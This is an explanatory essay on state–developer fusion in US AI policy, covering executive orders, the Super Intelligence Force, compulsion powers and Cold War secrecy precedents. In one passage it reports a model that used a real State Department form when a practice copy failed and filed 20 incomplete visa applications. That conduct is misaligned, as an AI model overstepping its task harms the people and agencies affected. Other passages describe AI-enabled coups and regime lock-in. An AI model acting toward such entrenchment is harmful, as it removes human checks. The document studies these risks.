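# Can a Democratic AI Power Stay Plural When Government and AI Developers Merge?

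## What does it mean for a democratic AI power to stay plural?

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models write software, find security holes in it and do a growing share of scientific research. Governments want them for defense and intelligence work. In the United States, where most of these companies are based, many executives and officials argue that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states, especially China, in AI. They trust a democracy with the technology because several groups in it share power and can stop one another. That trust makes sense only if those groups can still do so once the government and the AI companies depend on each other.

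A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other in capability. A government that has a dispute with one of them can therefore buy a comparable model from another, at least for now.

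On the government side, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys AI for the armed forces. The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and defends government networks. By June 2026 it was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* The Commerce Department controls exports, and it can require a single company to get a license for a specified export by sending it an is-informed letter. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models in June 2026. Commerce also houses the government's AI testing center. Many documents call it the Center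 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but according to Kornbluh's *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by November 2026.

### The case for democratic leadership

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he thinks another year or two of progress could produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Of a hundred million such minds, ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on making drones and ten million on intelligence. A nation three years behind might then resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If AI confers that much power, Amodei argues, the strongest nations should be democracies, especially because the same technology could make repression permanent. Anthropic adds, in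 a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, that the leaders in AI will shape the rules for everyone else.

A *democratic pole* is a democracy, or a group of democracies, that is one of the few leading powers in advanced AI. Amodei wants to build one as a coalition. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, withhold both from adversaries, and admit other countries as they met its standards.

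The people who make this argument often profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the technology executive Alexandr Wang told the new president in an advertisement that America must win "the AI War", and how the investor Marc Andreessen cited the Chinese threat to argue against safety regulation. Amodei's company also sells AI to the US government. These financial interests don't refute the argument, but they are a reason to check its steps. The physicist Max Tegmark considers the whole strategy flawed, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

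Suppose, though, that Amodei is right about how much power AI will confer. The argument is then roughly that whoever leads in advanced AI will hold decisive power, and that democracies should get there first because they would use it better than autocracies, since their rulers face limits. This assumes that the limits will still bind those rulers once they hold decisive power. A constitution that restrains a government with an ordinary army and police may not restrain one with a country of geniuses at its disposal.

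Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the actor most likely to seize power with AI and democracies competitive in AI as the second most likely, ahead of the AI companies. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards, and some democracies are already letting them erode. Amodei's rule is that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The rule is sensible, but it needs somebody outside the executive who can enforce it.

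A country has *internal pluralism* when it has several centers of power that can criticize, block or replace one another. Examples include a judge who can halt a program, a legislature that can cut off its money, and a company that can decline a contract. Internal pluralism differs from a spread of power across the world. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no country today earns more than a quarter of world output and no company as much as 1 percent. Those figures could stay the same even if every AI power became a dictatorship. Amodei worries about that outcome, with rival blocs each repressing their own populations.

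Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favors having a coalition of democracies run the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can), partly because the other members could oppose a government that became more authoritarian. That reasoning assumes that several governments have some meaningful control over the project. In Amodei's coalition, each nation keeps full authority over its own affairs, and most of the frontier developers would be in one member, the United States. Its allies could protest, and perhaps withhold chipmaking equipment, but they could not overrule its decisions. Public support for democracy is not guaranteed either. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military was a good way to govern. The figure was 31 percent in the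 countries most likely to join a coalition project.

### Fusion, regulation and backsliding

*State–developer fusion* means that the government and AI developers depend on each other so closely that neither can act as an outside check on the other. Contracts, secrecy, legal pressure and public ownership can all lead to it. So can *national-security framing*, which means presenting AI as a matter of national survival and thereby justifies secrecy and exceptional powers. The most visible route is *nationalization*, in which the government takes ownership of a developer or its assets. In *soft nationalization*, developers stay in private hands while government control over them grows. According to The Cairo Review, this is already underway in the United States. Fusion is broader than either form of nationalization because it also includes cases where the company is the stronger partner.

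A government can regulate AI developers without fusing with them, though people often mistake ordinary regulation for fusion. Amodei's June essay proposes fairly strict regulation. Outside evaluators would test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. This would give the state a great deal of power over a company, but only over those four dangers and with protections against political favoritism. The regulator would not depend on the company's success, and a company with customers besides the government could fight a bad decision in public.

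According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House on September 29, 2026. The pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The government gained almost no control over the companies, yet the event looks more like fusion than Amodei's proposal does, because the president endorsed the self-policing of firms that the government would otherwise oversee. How the two sides act when they disagree is therefore a better measure of fusion than the amount of state control. A military that runs on one company's model will hesitate to punish that company for breaking a safety law, and a company that needs the government's contracts, chips and power lines will hesitate to object to what the government does with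 its model. Amodei already saw some of this in January 2026, in technology companies' reluctance to criticize the US government.

Democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken the institutions that could remove them, can happen without an AI developer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists Russia and Turkey among the countries whose leaders have recently entrenched themselves, and neither has a frontier developer. A country can also suffer backsliding and fusion at once, which makes it hard to tell which is to blame when a newspaper is silenced or a court is intimidated. The distinction matters because a remedy for fusion may not fix backsliding. Loosening ties between the Pentagon and its AI suppliers, for example, would do little for a country whose president had already packed the courts.

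### What the press, the courts and elections need

Three of the checks within a democracy apply most directly to a partnership between the state and AI developers, and each needs a particular condition to work in practice.

Reporters cannot enter a classified data center, so they rely on documents and on insiders who are willing to talk. An employee who leaks from a private company risks losing their job, but once that employee holds a security clearance, talking about the same work can lead to prison.

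Courts need jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the case. In the US federal courts a person must first have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury, and someone who merely suspects secret surveillance will struggle to show one. The government may then invoke the *state secrets privilege*, its right to withhold evidence from a lawsuit when disclosure would harm national security. Even when a case gets past both obstacles, judges often practice *judicial deference*, accepting the executive's judgment on security matters without testing it fully. A frontier developer can make an unusually good plaintiff, because it knows what the government demanded and can show how the demand harmed it. It loses that advantage if the government is its biggest customer and it can't risk losing that business by suing.

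For an election to offer a real alternative, at least one serious candidate must want to do something different and be able to do it after taking office. If every major party accepts that AI is a matter of national survival, a new government will continue the same AI program. A candidate who wants change can also win and then discover that the state's computer systems no longer run without the developer they campaigned against.

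These checks depend on one another. Voters learn most of what they know about secret programs from reporters, and plaintiffs often get the facts they need for standing from reporters too. Court orders depend on officials expecting consequences if they ignore them. Secrecy probably does the widest damage because people can't sue over a program or vote against it if they have never heard of it.

### Why a loss might be permanent

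Countries have recovered from bad governments before, partly because rulers die and partly because the soldiers, police and clerks they rely on sometimes refuse orders. Advanced AI could weaken both limits. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders, even in an established democracy, could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them.

*Value lock-in* occurs when one set of values or rulers becomes so entrenched that later correction is nearly impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, raises the possibility that regimes could use AI to entrench themselves for an extremely long time. Forethought describes one way this could happen. A dominant government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government then gives that AGI authority over the military and the police, many of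 whose members are by then machines. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack can destroy the system, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. This is as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the matter to the Supreme Court.

A regime does not need all this in place at the start. Its leaders could secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure twenty more, and use those twenty to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come during a period of weak oversight that looked temporary, long before anyone had built a permanent system.

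Nobody knows how likely any of this is. The blog post Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, written by a proponent of the idea that AI could produce societies stable for billions of years, calls the main treatment of that idea "pretty hand-wavy". The case for protecting pluralism doesn't depend on stability lasting that long, though. If AI merely doubled the time it takes to dislodge a bad government, the checks that prevent one from entrenching itself would matter more than they do today. Lock-in is a risk even under rulers with good values, because a constitution that nobody can change also preserves its authors' mistakes.

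### The opposite worry

Many people think the companies are the greater threat. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted an *any-lawful-use term*, a contract clause letting the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the developer's policy forbids it. After the refusal, it issued a *supply chain risk designation*, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars the supplier from some or all defense work. In a statement that circulates online as *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, the Defense Secretary accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations and said that the president and the American people would decide, "not unelected tech executives".

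Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, warns that companies that go beyond what elected leaders require are asking for a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). On this view, government control of AI is democratic because voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do. A contractor who adds further conditions is overriding the voters. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who has argued against Anthropic's critics, treats this charge as separate from the complaints that the company was hypocritical or naive. People outside the defense industry and the Trump administration share the worry about corporate power. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that such a dangerous technology cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs.

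Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Forethought points out that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power, and that a private developer's AGI would by default answer to its chief executive or whoever governs the company. Amodei cites the East India Company, a business that took on many of the powers of a state, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

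The argument is weaker where "the government" means a few officials working in secret under laws that predate the technology. Amodei gives the example of the government recording every conversation in public places, which would probably not violate the US Constitution. AI could now search those recordings for signs of disloyalty. An any-lawful-use term would permit this unless a statute forbade it, even though no voter chose it. But a company's refusal is also weak protection, because it lasts only as long as management wants it to and rivals can undercut it. OpenAI and xAI both reached agreements with the Pentagon around the time Anthropic's collapsed. Forethought doubts that a private developer could hold out for long, because its government would probably step in, and do so hastily, if the company came close to building AGI.

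## How do a government and an AI developer grow together?

Governments that take control of a company usually do so gradually. They sign a contract, then ask for an early look at a product, then restrict whom the company can sell to, and no single step looks like a takeover. People accept these steps most readily when they believe ordinary politics is too slow to handle a danger they face.

### Declaring a threat

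Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out *securitization theory* in their book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody with authority successfully presents it as one. The speaker, usually a political leader or an official, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as a state or an economy. If an audience accepts the claim, the government then takes exceptional measures that people would not tolerate under the normal rules. Secrecy is one of the book's examples. If the audience doesn't accept the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

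In this theory, a government can securitize a danger whether it is real or imaginary, and in both cases people who ask for more evidence or time start to look irresponsible. Buzan and his co-authors generally regarded securitization as a failure of normal politics and preferred to return issues to ordinary debate.

Americans have warned of two different threats from AI. One is that China will get the most powerful systems first. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called American dominance of the technology a national-security imperative. The other threat is AI itself. In May 2023, before most officials had raised this alarm, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed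 the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Fear of China can lead a government to leave AI companies alone, while fear of the models can lead it to supervise them. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on AI security and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, as Fortune (2026) reported. But fear of the models had been growing since April, when Anthropic said it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The announcement alarmed federal officials and helped change the position of a White House that had tried to minimize regulation, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). By early May the administration was considering a plan to make the Pentagon safety-test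 the models that federal, state and local governments use, as Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported.

Securitization theory fits this sequence fairly well, except that the audience that accepted the claim was mostly officials and other companies. Nobody asked Congress or the voters. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq criticized the theory in 2005 for being vague about who the audience is and what persuades it. Didier Bigo, another critic, argues that the daily routines of officials and security experts do more than dramatic speeches to turn something into a security matter. The events of 2026 give his argument some support. In the order he eventually signed, Trump cited only "new national security considerations", which falls well short of claiming a threat to survival, yet the order still created secret procedures.

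### Contracts, clearances and commissions

The weakest form of government control is an ordinary purchase. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is little money for a company like Google, but a supplier that wants another contract has a reason to avoid disputes over the current one.

Classified work also requires security clearances. The government investigates the employees who will do the work, approves the buildings and networks they use, and can withdraw its approval. Cleared employees promise to keep the secrets for life. As a result, some people in the company know how an intelligence agency uses the model and others don't, and those who don't may include the staff who write the company's usage policy. Outsiders can usually find out that a contract exists and roughly what it is worth, but it is much harder for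 them to find out what the model does under it.

The US Army brought government and AI developers closer in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of the data company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army part-time on technology. The military has long given direct commissions to doctors and lawyers, and it needs people who understand AI. But these officers were also executives or advisers at companies that sell to the government or might want to. An executive who, as an officer, has advised on a military use of AI will find it awkward to criticize that use in public, and outsiders can't tell which role shaped the advice.

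### The executive order of June 2, 2026

Classified testing lets the government examine a model before anyone outside the company can use it. It became formal policy on June 2, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

The order gave several agencies, including the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattack and defense. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed a certain threshold and count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to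 the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a delay before public release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a mandatory license for new models. It creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't use the order as grounds to sue.

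The industry had considerable influence over these terms. The draft Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Politico called the cut to 30 days the AI industry's "latest victory" against heavier federal oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The framework is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for staying out. But the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. They also advise developers to arrange security clearances for the staff who will deal with the classified tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) likewise describes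 the scheme as voluntary in form but stresses the institutions it builds. Even before the order, the White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview from 50 organizations to another 70, partly on national-security grounds, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026). A company that has already met such an objection will probably not feel free to decline to take part.

The government carried out the order on time and mostly out of public view. On August 3 the White House said that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but an official said the White House still did not intend to broadcast it to everyone, according to The Next Web's *The White House says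 its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials went through it with companies on August 4, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, reports Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Uninvited companies did not learn the contents, and it was unclear whether any allied government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

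The reviews went ahead in the meantime. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini. In June the White House also reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models (Mahasenan, 2026, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*). The instruction came from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*. The sourcing is thin, but such an instruction would be consistent with how the White House handled the framework.

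The government and developers have decent reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A published benchmark of hacking skill could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Those reasons don't apply to the procedure, such as how a company becomes a trusted partner or what happens when it disputes a result. Critics with very different politics have complained about the secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the public won't learn the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies are taking part. *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry's power, also points out that only participating companies will know the details.

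The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also points out that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the government publish criteria for trusted partners and that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the process, because they have the secure facilities and take no money from the developers. These centers depend on the Pentagon for their contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the state, but an assessor who could disagree with the NSA would still be better than none.

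### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 the White House paired another executive order with the voluntary accord that AI executives signed. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy, so named because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

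Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. The other three leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

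The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15. Stan (2026) explains in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. The deadline is therefore about February 12, 2027. At the meeting, the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. They discussed no new laws or rules, which is consistent with Deccan Chronicle's earlier article, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may even let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards.

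The task force's first case involved a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way during May and August, and that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that delay "will not be tolerated". It put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process. A day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training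 and testing, including notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

So the government phrases its demands as commands, while the written rules remain optional. The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its warnings carry weight because its members' agencies buy from the companies, test their models or investigate them. Legislatures can amend laws and courts can interpret them, but both can do little about an understanding between a company and a few senior officials. The choice of Michael creates another difficulty, because he will design the process for handling reports of AI failures, and his department buys the same AI for the armed forces. The department has strong reasons to want the failures fixed but weaker ones to want them publicized.

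The government is itself divided. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Rival departments can slow one another down and sometimes leak against one another. This is a weak kind of pluralism, because the president can end the argument whenever he likes.

### Licenses and compulsion

The government can impose export licensing without a company's consent. US law requires a license to send certain technologies abroad, and showing a controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. That gives the Commerce Department leverage over any developer with foreign customers or foreign engineers. The department can impose a license requirement through an is-informed letter, without first writing a general rule and inviting public comment. The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic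 models lasted until the company had strengthened their security, according to Forlini. Because the letter goes only to the company and the law keeps license applications confidential, outsiders may never learn what the government asked for in return for a license unless the company discloses it.

The Defense Production Act goes further because it can make a company work for the government. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to get factories to supply the military. The parts that matter most here are these:

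- **Priorities and allocations (Title I).** The president can require a company to accept a contract needed for national defense and to fill it ahead of other customers' orders. He can also direct how scarce materials, services and facilities are used. Willful disobedience is a crime.
- **Expanding production (Title III).** The government can make loans, purchases and purchase commitments so that companies build capacity they wouldn't build otherwise.
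- **Information and cooperation (Title VII).** The government can require companies to supply information about their industry. It can also approve agreements among competitors and give them some protection from antitrust law.

The government could use Title I to get computing power by telling a cloud company to run the Pentagon's jobs first. It is much less clear that the act could force a developer to drop its restrictions on how customers use a model. The regulations allow a supplier to refuse a priority order for an item it doesn't supply. A developer could argue that a model without the usual restrictions is a product it has never sold. The government could reply that it wants the same model on different contract terms. No court had settled this question when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in early 2026.

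In 2023, President Biden used information-gathering powers under the Defense Production Act to make developers notify the government when they trained very large models. *US to evaluate upcoming models* also mentions this requirement. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The act leaves some room for outside scrutiny, because Congress has to renew most of its powers periodically and can attach conditions when it does. But the act can also shield a company from liability for what it did to comply, so a person harmed by a compelled use of AI might have nobody to sue for damages.

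### Shares and full ownership

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. It paid $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants promised to Intel under a 2022 law to support chip manufacturing. Two weeks earlier Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it got little formal control. Intel doesn't build frontier models, but the deal showed that a president could turn a subsidy into shares quickly, without a new vote in Congress.

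A government's shareholding is easier to see than a classified test, since a listed company must disclose it to investors. But it weakens outside scrutiny by creating a conflict of interest. The government also buys the company's products, writes its export rules and could investigate it, and tough enforcement would lower the value of the government's own shares. Competitors may reasonably wonder whether they're getting the same treatment.

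In the closest arrangement, the government owns the developer outright. Congress could authorize a purchase, or a compulsory taking with the compensation the Constitution requires. Some people expect this to happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would end up running a single national AGI project.

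Supporters of the *soft nationalization thesis* think outright government ownership is unlikely. They expect officials to respond to each new security worry with whichever tool gives them enough control, and to take ownership only as a last resort. Officials believe America leads because private companies compete, so they would see a takeover as a way of losing to China. A takeover would also be extremely hard to carry out. Some frontier laboratories belong to companies worth trillions of dollars that have built their other products around the laboratories' models, and shareholders would fight a takeover in Congress and in court. The Manhattan Project did not have to absorb an existing commercial industry of this size. Finally, the government probably has little need to own a company if it can inspect the company's models before release, block their export and put its own orders first.

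The record since 2024 mostly supports the thesis. The government has added pre-release access, export controls and incident reporting while leaving the developers in private hands. The evidence is mixed on the thesis's prediction that control will keep growing, because Trump scrapped Biden's reporting rule and the industry got the proposed 90 days of pre-release access cut to 30.

The practical argument against a single project could also weaken with time. It rests partly on the fact that a government couldn't easily draft or replace the tens of thousands of people who work in the industry. If AI systems come to do most of the research, an official who wanted to take over a laboratory would need its data centers and the models' weights (the files that contain a trained model) far more than its staff. A serious attack or accident could remove the political obstacles much faster.

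### What the government comes to need

The government also becomes more dependent on AI companies as the two grow closer. The June order tells CISA to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Once these institutions rely on such a model to find and fix their security holes, a dispute with its developer puts them at risk too. The White House had a customer's concern when it opposed the wider release of Mythos Preview. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that one of its worries was whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone.

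Several frontier developers are at a similar level, so the government can in principle switch between them, but switching takes time. Security officials must approve the new model for classified networks, engineers must rebuild the software that ran on the old one, and staff must learn where the new one fails. Switching is harder for an agency that has already let go of the people who did the work before the model did. There are also few possible replacements. If those companies all insisted on the same condition, the government would have to accept it, compel one of them, or do without their models.

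The case of the rocket company SpaceX suggests how such a dispute can go. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts after the two men fell out. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, then took it back within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that July that the administration had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that it couldn't cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the services. SpaceX kept its contracts and the government kept using its rockets, because neither side had found a way to punish the other without doing itself too much harm.

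## What did the bomb and the Cold War do to American checks?

Americans worried about a merger of state and science long before large AI models existed. During the Second World War and the Cold War, the US government hired many of the country's best physicists, kept a whole field of research secret and got private companies to help it spy. American democracy survived, which is encouraging, but some of its checks failed for years or decades.

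### The garrison state

The political scientist Harold Lasswell's *The Garrison State* (1941) described a possible future in which soldiers, his "specialists on violence", replaced businessmen as the most powerful group in society. He reasoned that once bombers could reach any city, civilians would be in as much danger as troops, and whoever ran the war would also have to run the factories and look after public morale. Officers would therefore learn the skills of managers and publicists, and they would judge every social change by what it added to fighting power. Because a few unhappy workers can stop a modern assembly line, the rulers would rely on propaganda, and on forced labor for people who refused to join in.

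Plebiscites, in which people can only show their support, would then replace elections. The rulers would suppress rival parties, and any assembly they kept would meet briefly to ratify their decisions. They would use war scares to make the public accept fewer consumer goods, and might want a real war when the scares stopped working. Lasswell thought this future probable but not inevitable, and wanted scholars to study how to delay or soften it.

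Twenty years later President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, gave two warnings in a televised speech, which the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)* reproduces. The country had acquired a permanent arms industry, and it spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. Eisenhower thought this was necessary, but he feared that the "military-industrial complex" would gain unwarranted influence. His less famous warning was that the government now paid for so much research that federal money might come to dominate scholars, and that there was an "equal and opposite danger" that public policy would become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". Eisenhower's speech describes state–developer fusion better than Lasswell's work does, because Lasswell expected the state to take over business, while Eisenhower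 saw that suppliers and experts could also capture the state.

### A bomb that Congress paid for without knowing

Congress kept meeting and voting throughout the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, but few members knew what they were paying for. Officials first used money Congress had approved for other Army work. In 1944 they needed more, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a few colleagues met privately with congressional leaders, who put $800 million into a spending bill under the heading "expediting production". About eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson. When House Speaker Sam Rayburn saw one of them talking to a journalist, he told the journalist that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the journalist didn't.

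In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy Robert Patterson (1945) reported that by February 1945 the project employed 120,000 people and members of Congress were getting restless. The War Department had refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit the plutonium works in Washington State. (Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, after becoming president.) Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee that funded the Army, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson scolded him for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer, and told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project himself. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of what the department had spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

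The country had good reason to hide the bomb during a world war. But Congress's control of spending did not work as a check, because the few members who knew about the project had agreed to keep the others from asking. Despite the secrecy, Soviet agents were working inside the Los Alamos laboratory while Engel was still trying to find out what the roads had cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports more than 1,500 leak investigations and describes the project as the template for later secret programs, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

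### Secret from the moment it exists

Scientists started the secrecy themselves. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission, for fear that Nazi Germany would use them. When they raised the matter with officials in April 1940, an admiral told them to impose whatever censorship they liked, since the government would do nothing. One of the papers they withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, so the physicists' restraint may have done much good. It also got them used to control, and Quist thinks peacetime secrecy seemed less strange to them afterwards. Officials also came to want more control. In a letter quoted in Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted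 Data*, Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, suggested that once a bomb looked practical, the government might put under control "practically every physicist in the country" with relevant knowledge.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 strengthened civilian control by moving the nuclear program from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission, but it also created a legal category called Restricted Data. In the version Congress passed in 1954, this covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on making the special nuclear material they need, and on using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. For most secrets, an official has to decide that the information needs protection. Restricted Data is "born classified", which means the law protects it from the moment somebody thinks of it, so a physicist who has never worked for the government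 could work out an idea at home and have no right to tell anyone.

The commission mostly enforced this by asking. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up their own research on uranium centrifuges at the commission's request.

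Industry also pushed for less secrecy because companies wanted to build reactors. The 1954 act therefore made declassification easier, and the commission began issuing permits that let businesses see Restricted Data with civilian uses. A company with a permit could then read information that a newspaper could not print. The June 2026 order on AI similarly provides for early access by "trusted partners". But the United States has no born-classified rule for AI, and developers can usually publish their research.

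### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and later led the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 they recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead anyway. In December 1953 the commission told Oppenheimer that it doubted he should keep his security clearance.

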